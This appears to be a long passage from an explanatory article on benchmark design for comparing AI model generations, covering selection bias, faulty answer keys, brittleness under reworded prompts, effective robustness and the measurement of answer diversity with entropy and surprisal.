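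Some situations are unusual even though each of their parts is ordinary. To find them, a designer lists common circumstances, estimates how often they occur together, and keeps the combinations that are rare but realistic. If 10% of a café's customers are students, 10% come before nine and 10% have a voucher, only about one in 1,000 has all three, assuming the three are unrelated. An item might describe a student who buys a £5 breakfast at half past eight with a £1 voucher. The café applies the larger of a 20% student discount and a 10% early discount, then subtracts the voucher, so the price is £3. This tests whether a model can apply familiar rules together, but not whether it knows rare facts. Each extra rule also makes the item harder, so a failure may not be due to rarity.

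### Exceptions and repeated failures

Experts know where the usual rule fails, so a test designer can ask each of them for a rule and a case that breaks it, then have a second expert answer the question without seeing the first expert's answer. For example, a doctor might describe a patient rescued from a house fire who shows 99% on a standard pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip. The reading is unreliable because the device registers blood carrying carbon monoxide as blood carrying oxygen.

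Exceptions that experts know about can reveal that a model applies a rule where it doesn't hold, in cases where a mistake would matter. But experts tend to remember famous exceptions, which textbooks repeat, so they may appear many times in a model's training data. Less famous exceptions can be found in professional forums, which the LPFQA benchmark (2025) draws on.

The simplest method is to give a model a large pool of questions several times and keep those it usually fails. This needs no theory of what makes a question hard, so it can find weaknesses nobody was looking for. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example made entirely of common words. Someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the question is what "it" refers to. Most of the models tested for the paper in early 2025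 did not choose the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first over 85% of the time.

Selecting test items for their low pass rates leaves out items that are rare but easy, and a low pass rate doesn't show why a model fails. The selection also depends partly on chance in the model's results, which can distort any later comparison.

### How selection can create a gain or a loss

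Suppose an old and a new model both have a 50% chance of passing each of 1,000 items. A designer tests the old model once on each item and keeps the 500 or so that it failed. The old model's recorded score on this difficult set is 0%. The new model scores about 50% on the same items, so it seems to have improved by about 50 points, although the two models are equally good.

The designer might instead keep the 500 items that the old model passed, to check that the new model can still do them. The old model's recorded score is now 100% and the new model again scores 50%, so the new model seems to have lost 50 points. A team that tests a new model only on its predecessor's successes will find losses in almost any successor. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme are usually less extreme on a repeat test.

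The same bias can hide a real decline. If the new model passes each item with a probability of only 0.4, it is worse than the old model on every item but still seems to gain 40 points on the items the old model failed.

Repeating the test before selecting items helps, but not enough. Suppose the old model has a pass probability of 0.9 on half of the items and 0.1 on the other half. If the designer keeps the items that the model fails in a single run, some of them are easy, and the model's true pass rate on the whole selection is 18%, not 0%. If the designer keeps only the items that the model fails three times in a row, nearly all of them are hard, but the model's true pass rate is still 10%. An identical new model would therefore seem to gain 10 points.

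The most reliable remedy is to choose items by a criterion that doesn't depend on any model's answers, such as page views or an expert's judgement. If the designer selects items based on failures, they should retest both models on those items after the selection. In the first example, the old model would then score about 50% on the items it had failed, the same as the new model, and the false gain would disappear.

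Fresh attempts remove the effect of luck, but the selected items may still be harder for the old model than for the new one. For example, the old model might have a pass probability of 0.9 on half of the items and 0.1 on the other half, while the new model has the reverse. Both would average 50% over the whole pool. On the items that the old model failed once, fresh attempts would give the old model 18% and the new model 82%. That difference is real for those items, but it doesn't show that the new model is better at difficult questions in general.

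The designer can avoid this by selecting items that a third model fails, preferably one from another developer. This treats the two models equally only if the third is not much more similar to one than to the other. Developers train on text that includes output from one another's models, so using several outside models is safer than using one.

### Wrong answer keys

Vendrow and colleagues quote a question from SVAMP, a benchmark of school arithmetic. A person has 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question asks how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key gives 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag, so a model gets a point for carelessly dividing 28 by 14 and none for the correct answer, 14.

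A better model can therefore score lower than a worse one. In this invented test of 100 difficult items, 20 have answer keys containing a common mistake that the new model makes less often. The last row assumes that a model is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong key.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on 80 items with correct keys | 48 | 56 |
| Points on 20 items with wrong keys | 14 | 4 |
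| Published score | 62 | 60 |
| Answers that are really correct | 54 | 72 |

The new model improved by 18 points, and its published score fell by 2.

Choosing questions for difficulty concentrates wrong answer keys in the selected set, even if they are spread evenly over the original pool. When a model's failures determine which questions count as difficult, a more accurate model produces a set with a higher proportion of wrong keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong. A model that truly answers 90% of questions correctly fails about 95 of the other 950. If it also disagrees with all 50 wrong keys, these make up 34% of its recorded failures. For a model with a true accuracy of 99%, they would make up 84%.

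Calderon and colleagues found this pattern in their own benchmark. They examined the 237 facts for which four leading models each failed at least one question, and removed 43 (18%) as faulty. In a sample of 50 facts where only three of the four models had failed, they found errors in three (6%). Rare facts also have fewer sources for checking the answer key, and ElephantBench consists entirely of questions on which sources disagree.

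To clean older benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues sampled questions from 15 of them, tested several leading models on the samples, and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' recorded failures. The models still failed some valid questions, including the one about coffee and ink, although many people had assumed that the last few errors on these tests were only noise.

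Expert authorship does not ensure correct answer keys, even in newer and harder benchmarks. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of original mathematics problems that can take researchers hours or days. According to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected edition of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. The hardest tier had errors in 19 of 50 problems (38%), compared with 128 of 300 (43%) in the other tiers.

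Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing blog's summary of the corrected edition, reports that scores rose for all models while rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, comparing an old model's score on the original edition with a new model's score on the corrected one would overstate the improvement.

Programming benchmarks usually use automatic tests instead of an answer key. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to the harder SWE-bench Pro. It had examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public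 tasks are also broken. The figure was 27.4% in an automated review with a final human check and 34.1% in a review by software engineers. OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so an independent audit would be useful.

Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make correct solutions fail because the tests require details that the instructions never mention. Others let incomplete solutions pass. These lenient tests can hide a decline by passing both an old model's complete fix and a new model's half-finished one. Leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks.

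How a designer looks for errors can introduce another bias. If the designer checks only the items that the new model failed, corrections can raise its score but never lower it. Vendrow and colleagues' method has a milder version of this weakness because it misses faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key. To compare two generations, a reviewer should check every item on which either model disagrees with the key, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model gave which answer. The designer then has to rescore both models with the corrected key.

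### A matched common item for every edge case

A new model may score lower on rare items because it has lost rare knowledge in particular, because it is worse at everything, or because it gives its answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. To tell these explanations apart, a designer can pair each rare item with a common one that has the same form, the same kind of answer and about the same number of steps.

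| Source | Edge case | Matched common item |
|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | Year in which the cartoonist Doğan Güzel was born | Year in which the cartoonist Charles Schulz was born |
| Under-represented language | A question in Bengali | The same question in English |
| Usage log | Old British needle size 10 in millimetres | American needle size 10 in millimetres |
| Unusual combination | A breakfast with competing discounts and a voucher | A restaurant bill with tax and a tip, split between friends |
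| Expert exception | Reliability of a normal oxygen reading after a house fire | Reliability of the same reading in a healthy person at rest |

The cartoonists' birth years are a better test than their nationalities, because a model could guess from Güzel's name that he is Turkish.

The designer then subtracts the change on common items from the change on rare ones. If the rare score falls from 60% to 50% while the common score rises from 90% to 92%, the difference is −12 points, and competence narrowing is a plausible explanation. If both scores fall by 10 points, the difference is zero, and the designer should look for a general loss or a fault in the test. The designer should still report the two scores separately, because the difference alone doesn't show whether narrowing is absolute or relative.

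Matched items can also reveal a loss of common knowledge, such as the loss that occurs in heavily compressed models. Like the rare items, they have to be hard enough that models get some of them wrong. The designer should not choose them based on which items either of the compared models fails, because that would bring back the selection bias.

Matching each rare item with a common one halves the number of rare items that fit a fixed budget. But a designer will usually learn more about narrowing from 500 pairs than from 1,000 rare items alone, because without the common items, a drop in the score on rare items has too many possible explanations.

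## Testing brittleness with variations of the same item

A matched common item helps show whether a model fails because a subject is rare, but not whether it fails because of the question's wording. To test for that, a designer writes several variants of each item and checks whether the model's success changes when it shouldn't.

### From one item to a family

This invented family starts from a school arithmetic question. The last column gives the results of a model that tried each variant ten times.

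| Variant | Text | Correct answer | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria buys 3 notebooks at £4 each and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? | £8 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | Maria hands over a £20 note for three notebooks that cost £4 apiece. What change is she due? | £8 | 10 |
| Typos | Maria buys 3 notebokos at £4 each and pasy with a £20 note. How much chnage does she get? | £8 | 9 |
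| Padding | The original with five quotation marks at each end | £8 | 4 |
| New names | Tomasz buys 3 lampshades at £4 each and pays with a £20 note. How much change does he get? | £8 | 10 |
| New numbers | Maria buys 6 notebooks at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? | £2 | 9 |
| New meaning | Maria buys 3 notebooks for £4 altogether and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? | £16 | 6 |

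Before testing any model, the designer asks someone who hasn't seen the original to solve each variant, and discards those that no longer have the expected answer. For example, deleting small words might produce "Maria buys 3 notebooks £4, pays £20 note". The £4 could now be the price of one notebook or of all three, so a model that answers £16 in change isn't wrong.

The five variants from paraphrase to new numbers should be as easy as the original. The model passed them 84% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the original, and six of its eight failures were on the quotation-mark variant. The designer reports the variant with a new meaning separately because it tests whether the model notices a change that matters. If all four wrong answers were £8, the model probably overlooked the word "altogether".

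Published checks have found very different numbers of faults. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to damage them, and it found only five that had lost something essential. One kind of damage was splitting a phrase such as "greater than". Human experts who labelled a smaller sample mostly agreed with the model. For *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked two experienced programmers to solve one instance of each of their 60 programming templates, then reworded ten templates and corrected the automatic tests in ten cases. Templates need especially careful checking because one mistake can affect every instance.

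### Surface changes in current models

Researchers tested language software with variations of the same item before chatbots became common. CheckList (2020) tested whether the software gave the same output after harmless changes to the input. GSM-Symbolic (2024) later changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic questions, which lowered the scores of many models of the time.

Brittlebench applies 15 surface changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The changes fall into four groups: damage to words (such as typos, deleted small words and extra spaces), padding at both ends, added context (such as a persona), and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows the largest score drop in each group for five of the eight models, in points averaged over the benchmarks.

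| Model | Original score (%) | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more than most people make. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may be unusually easy, since a language model wrote them and may have tidied up the phrasing. A benchmark meant to reflect real use therefore needs some paraphrases written by people and a realistic number of typos.

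These results provide little evidence about whether newer models are less brittle. The only two models of the same size from one developer are Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are versions of the same generation. The newer one lost less from padding and added context but slightly more from damaged words. The 95% intervals for the two padding figures overlap widely, so the improvement on padding is uncertain.

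Whether Llama 3.3 appears to improve on Llama 3.1 depends on how the questions are worded. Llama 3.3 scored 1.7 points higher on the original questions but 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on each of the three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases.

### Isolated failures within a template

Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal a weakness that typos and paraphrases miss. A model may solve the problem for most numbers but repeatedly fail for a particular one. Honarvar and colleagues tested for this with Turbulence, a benchmark of 60 programming templates. One template asks for a Python function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, and the positions change between instances. Each template had 100 instances, and each of 22 models tried every instance five times. A program ran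 the code on fixed test cases and compared its outputs with those of a correct solution on random inputs.

In one template, the model has to count the parts of a grid that contain a given number of whole numbers. Llama 3.1 405B wrote correct code in all five attempts when the number was 107, and incorrect code in all five when it was 111. One incorrect solution counted only nonzero entries. Nothing about 111 makes the problem harder, so a test with a single instance could have made the model look either able or unable to solve it.

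The table shows how three successive OpenAI models did on the 60 templates. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model nearly always chooses the most probable word.

| Model | Temperature | All 500 attempts right | Some failures, but every instance solved at least once | Some instances solved, others never | No instance solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | default | 2 | 27 | 31 | 0 |
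| GPT-4 | default | 8 | 29 | 21 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 20 | 2 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |

At the default temperature, the number of templates solved perfectly rose from 2 to 13, and the number with at least one instance that the model never solved fell from 31 to 21. By these counts, brittleness decreased. But all three models are several generations old, GPT-3.5 Turbo was a cheaper model than GPT-4, and Honarvar and colleagues don't present the counts as a statistical comparison. Their significance tests found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and GPT-4o at temperature 0.

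A model can fail an instance five times in a row by chance, even if it is able to solve it. If its pass probability is 0.5 on every instance, it fails a given instance five times in a row 3.1% of the time (0.5^5). With 100 instances, there is a 96% chance that this happens at least once, so the template would probably be counted as having unsolvable instances even though the model is equally likely to pass each one. At a pass probability of 0.8, the chance of at least one such streak is only about 3%. At temperature 0, the repeats are nearly identical, so five failures provide little more evidence than one. A designer can check an apparent gap by rerunning the failed instances, perhaps 20 times each at the default temperature.

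Some instances are also legitimately harder than others. Models often made mistakes when the two positions in a list were equal or adjacent, edge cases that human programmers get wrong too. In one template, the task is to count a set's subsets of a given size. For sizes above 60, most models wrote code that builds every subset before counting them, which works for small sets but runs out of time or memory at these sizes. Failures like these are useful evidence of difficulty, but not of sensitivity to changes that shouldn't matter.

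### Small changes that should alter the answer

A model that ignores small changes will handle typos and new names well, but it will also miss small changes that alter the correct answer. Contrast sets, introduced in 2020, test for this by editing an item slightly so that its correct answer changes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) applied the idea to 12 models. It added a short update to each question that made a different option correct, then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly kept its old answer.

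On common-sense questions, models kept the old answer 15.1% of the time on average. The rate was 8.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.7% for GPT-5.4, 11.9% for Grok 4.20 and 15.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So these models usually respond to a change that matters, but not always. With only 200 questions, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be correct, because human reviewers judged that only 94.3% of a sample of updates had the intended effect.

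The same models did much worse on questions about the safe course of action, where they kept the old answer 32.4% of the time. For example, waiting is normally safer than interfering with a running process, but not when that process is encrypting a company's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the old answer in 43.8% of these cases. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions about sharing limited resources correctly before the update, but then kept the old answer 90% of the time. A high score on the original questions therefore doesn't show that a model will change its answer when the details require it.

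To compare generations, a benchmark needs both changes that should leave the answer the same, such as typos, and changes that should alter it. If a new model does better on typos but worse when the answer should change, it may simply be less sensitive to small differences.

### Four ways to score a family

Researchers summarise results on a family in several ways, and the choice can decide whether a model looks brittle:

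- **Mean drop** is the score on the originals minus the average score on the variants. It is the easiest to interpret, but a large loss on one kind of variant can disappear in the average.
- **Worst-variant score** is the score on whichever kind of variant the model handles worst. It reveals such a loss, but it tends to fall as the designer adds more kinds of variant, partly by chance.
- **Share of families fully passed** counts a family only if the model passes every variant in it. It suits users who need the model to work every time.
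- **Agreement** is the chance that two variants of the same item have the same result, whether right or wrong. A model that fails everything has perfect agreement, so this figure is useful only next to accuracy.

Suppose three models each try ten variants of every item once, and each passes 95% of its attempts. Model A has a 95% chance of passing each variant. Model B passes all ten variants of 95% of the items and fails every variant of the other 5%. Model C fails the variant with typos for half of the items and passes everything else.

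| | Average score | Worst-variant score | Families fully passed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | about 95% | 60% | 90.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Model C | 95% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

Only Model C is sensitive to wording. Model A has a 95% chance of answering each variant correctly, whatever the wording, yet it passes all ten variants in only about 60% of the families, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60. So a low share of fully passed families doesn't by itself prove sensitivity to wording. The worst-variant score clearly separates A from C, while agreement barely distinguishes them.

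In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. They wrote ten related prompts for each and measured reliable@10, the share of these families in which a model passes every prompt. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but its reliable@10 was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%.

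If GPT-5 had a 0.959 probability of passing each prompt regardless of wording, chance alone would reduce its reliable@10 to about 66% (0.959^10). The actual figure is higher, probably because its failures were concentrated in certain families. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is sensitive to wording, but a user with ten similar requests still has a good chance of seeing at least one fail.

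Dong and colleagues also report a relative drop of 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. GPT-5's drop is much smaller partly because its accuracy is higher, so not all of the difference reflects a gain in reliability. Even a model that passes every prompt with probability 0.8, regardless of wording, would fully pass only 11% of families of ten prompts, a relative drop of 87%.

Some of the related prompts are also harder than the originals. Besides rephrasing prompts and adding extra requirements, the team changed existing requirements, for instance from at least 400 words to around 450, so a 700-word essay that satisfies the original prompt fails the new one. In a pilot test, Qwen3-8B was especially unreliable when asked for "around" a given length. To measure sensitivity to wording, a designer has to score the rephrased prompts separately from those with a new requirement. Models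 still rank differently on accuracy and reliability. Gemma 3 27B, for example, ranked 17th of the 46 models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

### Separating wording from chance

A model may pass one wording and fail another because the wording matters or because its answers vary even when the wording stays the same. To find out which, the designer has to run the original and each variant several times.

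If a model passes eight of the ten variants of an item, with one attempt at each, it might have a pass probability of 0.8 on every variant, or it might always pass those eight and always fail the other two. Five attempts at each variant would distinguish these possibilities, because a model with a pass probability of 0.8 on a variant would fail all five attempts only about once in 3,000 times.

The variance of the results can be split accordingly:

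total variance = variance between items + variance between variants of an item + variance between repeats of a variant.

In this example, the variance within the item is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. All of it is between repeats if every variant has a pass probability of 0.8, or between variants if the model always fails the same two. Even with five attempts per variant, pass rates differ between variants by chance. When every variant has a pass probability of 0.8, the variance of these pass rates is 0.16/5 = 0.032, which the designer has to subtract before attributing the rest to wording.

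Romanou and colleagues report that changes in wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. However, they ran each variant only once and acknowledge that these shares include run-to-run variation, so the true share for wording may be smaller.

Comparing shares of variance across generations can also mislead. Suppose the variance between items falls from 0.15 to 0.05 because the new model solves many items that the old one always failed, while the variance due to wording stays at 0.05. The share due to wording rises from 25% to 50%, although the new model is no more sensitive to wording than the old one. The designer should therefore compare the variances themselves as well as their shares.

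Rerunning the original questions alongside the variants can also reveal faults in a test. GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points from each of ten Brittlebench changes, including ones as different as adding a persona and splitting words. Losses this similar might have a common cause other than wording, perhaps a difference in how the tests ran, which a rerun would help to check.

A benchmark designer can give each model ten variants of each item and ten repeats of the original. If the model gets all ten right in 60% of the sets of repeats and 60% of the sets of variants, there is no sign of sensitivity to wording. If it gets all ten right in 90% of the sets of repeats but only 60% of the sets of variants, the variants cause the difference. The designer then has to establish whether some variants are harder than the original.

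### Effective robustness

A new generation usually does better than the old one on both original and altered items, so the drop between them may change just because the general level has risen. A model that scores 10% on the originals can't lose 20 points. Effective robustness takes this into account. Taori and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for image recognition. The designer plots many models' scores on altered items against their scores on the originals, fits a line, and calculates

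effective robustness = actual score on altered items − score predicted by the line.

Suppose an old model scores 70% on the original items and 60% on altered ones, and its successor scores 90% and 84%. The drop shrinks from 10 points to 6, but if the line predicts altered-item scores of 58% for the old model and 86% for the new one, effective robustness falls from +2 points to −2. The successor handles altered items much better than its predecessor, but not as well as its improvement on the originals would suggest.

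The line can mislead if it depends on too few models, and Brittlebench's results show how badly. Fitting a straight line to the typo scores of the six models other than the two Llama 70B models gives

predicted score = 1.056 × original score − 12.05.

The effective robustness of Llama 3.1 70B is then +1.4 points and that of Llama 3.3 70B +0.9. But the slope depends heavily on one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 43% on the originals while the other five scored between 74% and 82%. Without it, the figures become +5.4 and +4.4. Effective robustness appears to fall from 3.1 to 3.3 with either line, but the drop of 0.5 or 1.0 points is too small to distinguish from chance with one run of each test.

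The two Llama models lie outside the range of the other five, so the second line has to extrapolate. New frontier models often pose the same problem at the high end, because they score higher than all the models used to fit the line. The relationship may also bend near 100%, so researchers often convert percentages to another scale before fitting.

Leaked test questions cause a different error. If a new model was trained on the original items, its score on them is too high, which makes its predicted score on altered items too high as well. Its effective robustness then falls even if it handles altered items as well as before. The drop is still useful information, but it comes from the inflated original score. Fitting the line to models from many developers, and using fresh items that none of them were trained on, reduces both problems.

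### Crude answer matching

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from the program that extracts the answers. A program that looks for a letter between two markers will score "The answer is B" as wrong because the markers are missing. If padding makes a model omit the markers more often, its score falls even when it still chooses the right option.

Brittlebench's scoring program looked for such markers, and some of its results probably include this error. When the prompt contained a few solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33% on the original questions but 11% when the questions had quotation marks at each end. Random guessing would usually score 20–25% on these tests, which mostly offer four or five options, so the model was probably giving many answers that the program couldn't read. Padding produced the largest drops for several open models, so those figures may exaggerate the loss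 of ability.

But unreadable answers don't explain all of the drops. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where the program couldn't find an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. Asking the model to reason step by step barely reduced the drop, with accuracy falling from 93.0% to 90.6%. In the main results, these three changes lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. However, the main results weight each benchmark equally, while the separate analysis gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions, so the difference between 5.1 and 2.8 points can't be attributed to answer matching alone. In relative terms, errors rose by 35% in the separate analysis, compared with 24% in the main results.

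Programming tests provide a stronger check because the scoring program runs the model's code instead of searching its response for an answer letter. Across the models and settings in Turbulence, an average of 35.3% of attempts failed. Only 0.4% of attempts failed because the function was missing, had the wrong name or took the wrong number of inputs. In most of the other failures, the code ran but gave wrong results. Formatting therefore explains about 1% of Turbulence's failures, and the uneven results within its templates can't be mainly due to scoring errors.

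Scoring models by running their code can also mislead, though. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming questions, models copied the stray spaces into their code, as in "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran. With damaged words, Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 37% to 1%. A user would receive broken code, but the model's logic was often sound, and splitting a variable name is arguably a change that should matter. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by altering only the English around the code.

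For multiple-choice questions, the designer should save every reply, have a person or a second program score a sample, and count the replies that the scoring program can't read for each model and variant. If a new model's unreadable answers rise from 2% to 8% on padded questions, as much as 6 points of its drop in accuracy may be due to formatting. Any unreadable replies left out of the score should still be reported, because software that depends on a fixed format may fail on them too.

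## Measuring the range of a model's answers

To detect output narrowing, a benchmark designer has to give a model the same open request, such as "Name a tree", many times and measure how much its answers differ from one another. The designer can also measure how much they differ from other models' answers, but that is a separate property, and one can increase while the other decreases.

### Entropy and surprisal in a small example

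Suppose a model names a tree ten times and says oak five times, maple twice, pine twice and birch once. The simplest measure is the number of different answers, here four, but it gives birch as much weight as oak. Entropy takes the frequencies into account. If *p* is the share of each different answer,

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*,

measured in bits. For this model it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.76 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of answers, about 3.4, which means the model's answers are as varied as 3.4 equally common ones.

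Surprisal measures how unusual an answer is among other models' answers. In the One-Word Census, Parikh calculates it as

surprisal = −log₂ [(times other models gave the answer + 1) ÷ (*N* + *V*)],

where *N* is the number of answers from other models and *V* is the number of different answers from all the models, including the one being scored. The added 1 keeps the result finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that its answers are, on average, half as likely to come from the other models.

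Suppose the other models gave 124 answers, of which 105 were oak, 15 maple, 3 pine and 1 birch. *N* + *V* is then 128, and the surprisal is 0.27 bits for oak, 3 for maple, 5 for pine and 6 for birch. The table compares the model above with its successor and two models whose answers never vary.

| Model | Ten answers | Different answers | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
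| Old | 5 oak, 2 maple, 2 pine, 1 birch | 4 | 1.76 | 3.4 | 2.34 |
| New | 7 oak, 1 maple, 1 pine, 1 birch | 4 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 1.59 |
| Always oak | 10 oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Always birch | 10 birch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 |

The new model names the same four trees as the old one, so counting different answers doesn't detect the narrowing that entropy does. A high surprisal score doesn't show that a model's answers are varied, because the model that always answers "birch" has the highest surprisal and no range.

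Measured entropy and the number of different answers both depend on the number of attempts. A model that is equally likely to name any of 100 trees has an entropy of 6.6 bits, but the entropy measured from eight attempts can't exceed 3 bits, even if all eight answers are different. Each generation therefore needs the same number of attempts, and eight are too few to compare models whose answers vary widely.

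### What 105 models choose

In the October 2026 version of the census, Parikh put 96 prompts to 105 models, usually eight times each, and got 78,348 usable answers. Of the prompts, 95 name a category, as in "Name a cheese. Reply with one word only," and the other just asks for a word.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Hammer accounted for 95% of tools and the Sahara for 99% of deserts. Answers varied far more in other categories. For example, honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23% of answers. When any word was allowed, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The top answer was also the answer most common in ordinary text in only 14 categories, so word frequency doesn't explain these results. The remaining answers were often concentrated on the runner-up, and mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

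Average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small open model. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and judged 15 to be valid. Most of the other seven belonged to the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. High surprisal can therefore come from mistakes as well as unusual choices.

The one-word format lets a program score answers by matching words, but it also affects the results. Without the one-word instruction, the models still named oak first in 95% of replies, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. The ranking of models by surprisal also changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two formats. The census is therefore better evidence about which answers models give most often than about which of two similar models is more conventional.

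### Comparison with people

Parikh compared the models with people using surveys from around 2004, in which US undergraduates listed members of a category, and counted the first item on each list. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

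Countries were the clearest exception. The United States was the first country that 66% of the students named, but it appeared in two of the models' 820 answers, which were usually Japan, France or Canada.

Each student contributed one answer per category and each model up to eight, so the pooled figures mix repetition by one model with agreement between models. In 14 categories with more detailed data, Parikh gave each model a single vote, and the gap remained, with an effective number of answers of 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the students were also writing lists, while the models were not. A more diverse group of people would probably have given even more varied answers.

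### The effect of each training stage

Parikh also ran the prompts 20 times on versions of four open models from different stages of training. The arrows in the table go from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For Nemotron, they go directly from the base model to the final one.

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Answers that match the 105 models' favourite (%) | Entropy (bits) |
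|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 → 2.44 → 2.18 → 2.15 | 23 → 54 → 58 → 57 | 3.19 → 1.35 → 1.15 → 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 → 3.74 → 3.36 → 3.26 | 25 → 37 → 43 → 42 | 3.04 → 1.87 → 1.49 → 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 → 5.62 → 5.75 → 5.92 | 5 → 22 → 19 → 18 | 3.92 → 2.93 → 2.88 → 3.00 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 6.81 → 3.57 | 15 → 40 | 3.41 → 2.04 |

Wherever the training stages can be separated, supervised fine-tuning had by far the largest effect on the range of answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it reduced the effective number of answers from about 9 to 2.5, and the later stages reduced it only to 2.1.

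Part of this drop occurs because fine-tuning removes base-model outputs that aren't answers, not because the range of answers narrows. To exclude these outputs, Parikh compared the probabilities that the base models assigned to about six common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the 105 models' favourite answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that much of the sameness begins in the base model.

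### Newer models in the census

Parikh tested whether surprisal falls from one release to the next, using 58 models from six lineages. Across all of them, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, so later models tended to give more common answers. If release order made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.042).

But these lineages mix small models with flagships. The Gemini series, for example, includes both 2.5 Pro and the cheaper 3.6 Flash. When Parikh separated the small models from the flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily occur by chance (p = 0.42).

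| Lineage | Correlation within tiers |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | −0.89 |
| Qwen flagships | −0.70 |
| Grok | −0.60 |
| GPT | −0.47 |
| Claude flagships | +0.40 |
| DeepSeek | no steady direction |

Four of the six lineages therefore became more conventional, but there is no general trend. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014). Parikh excluded Claude after seeing the results and treats the result as exploratory.

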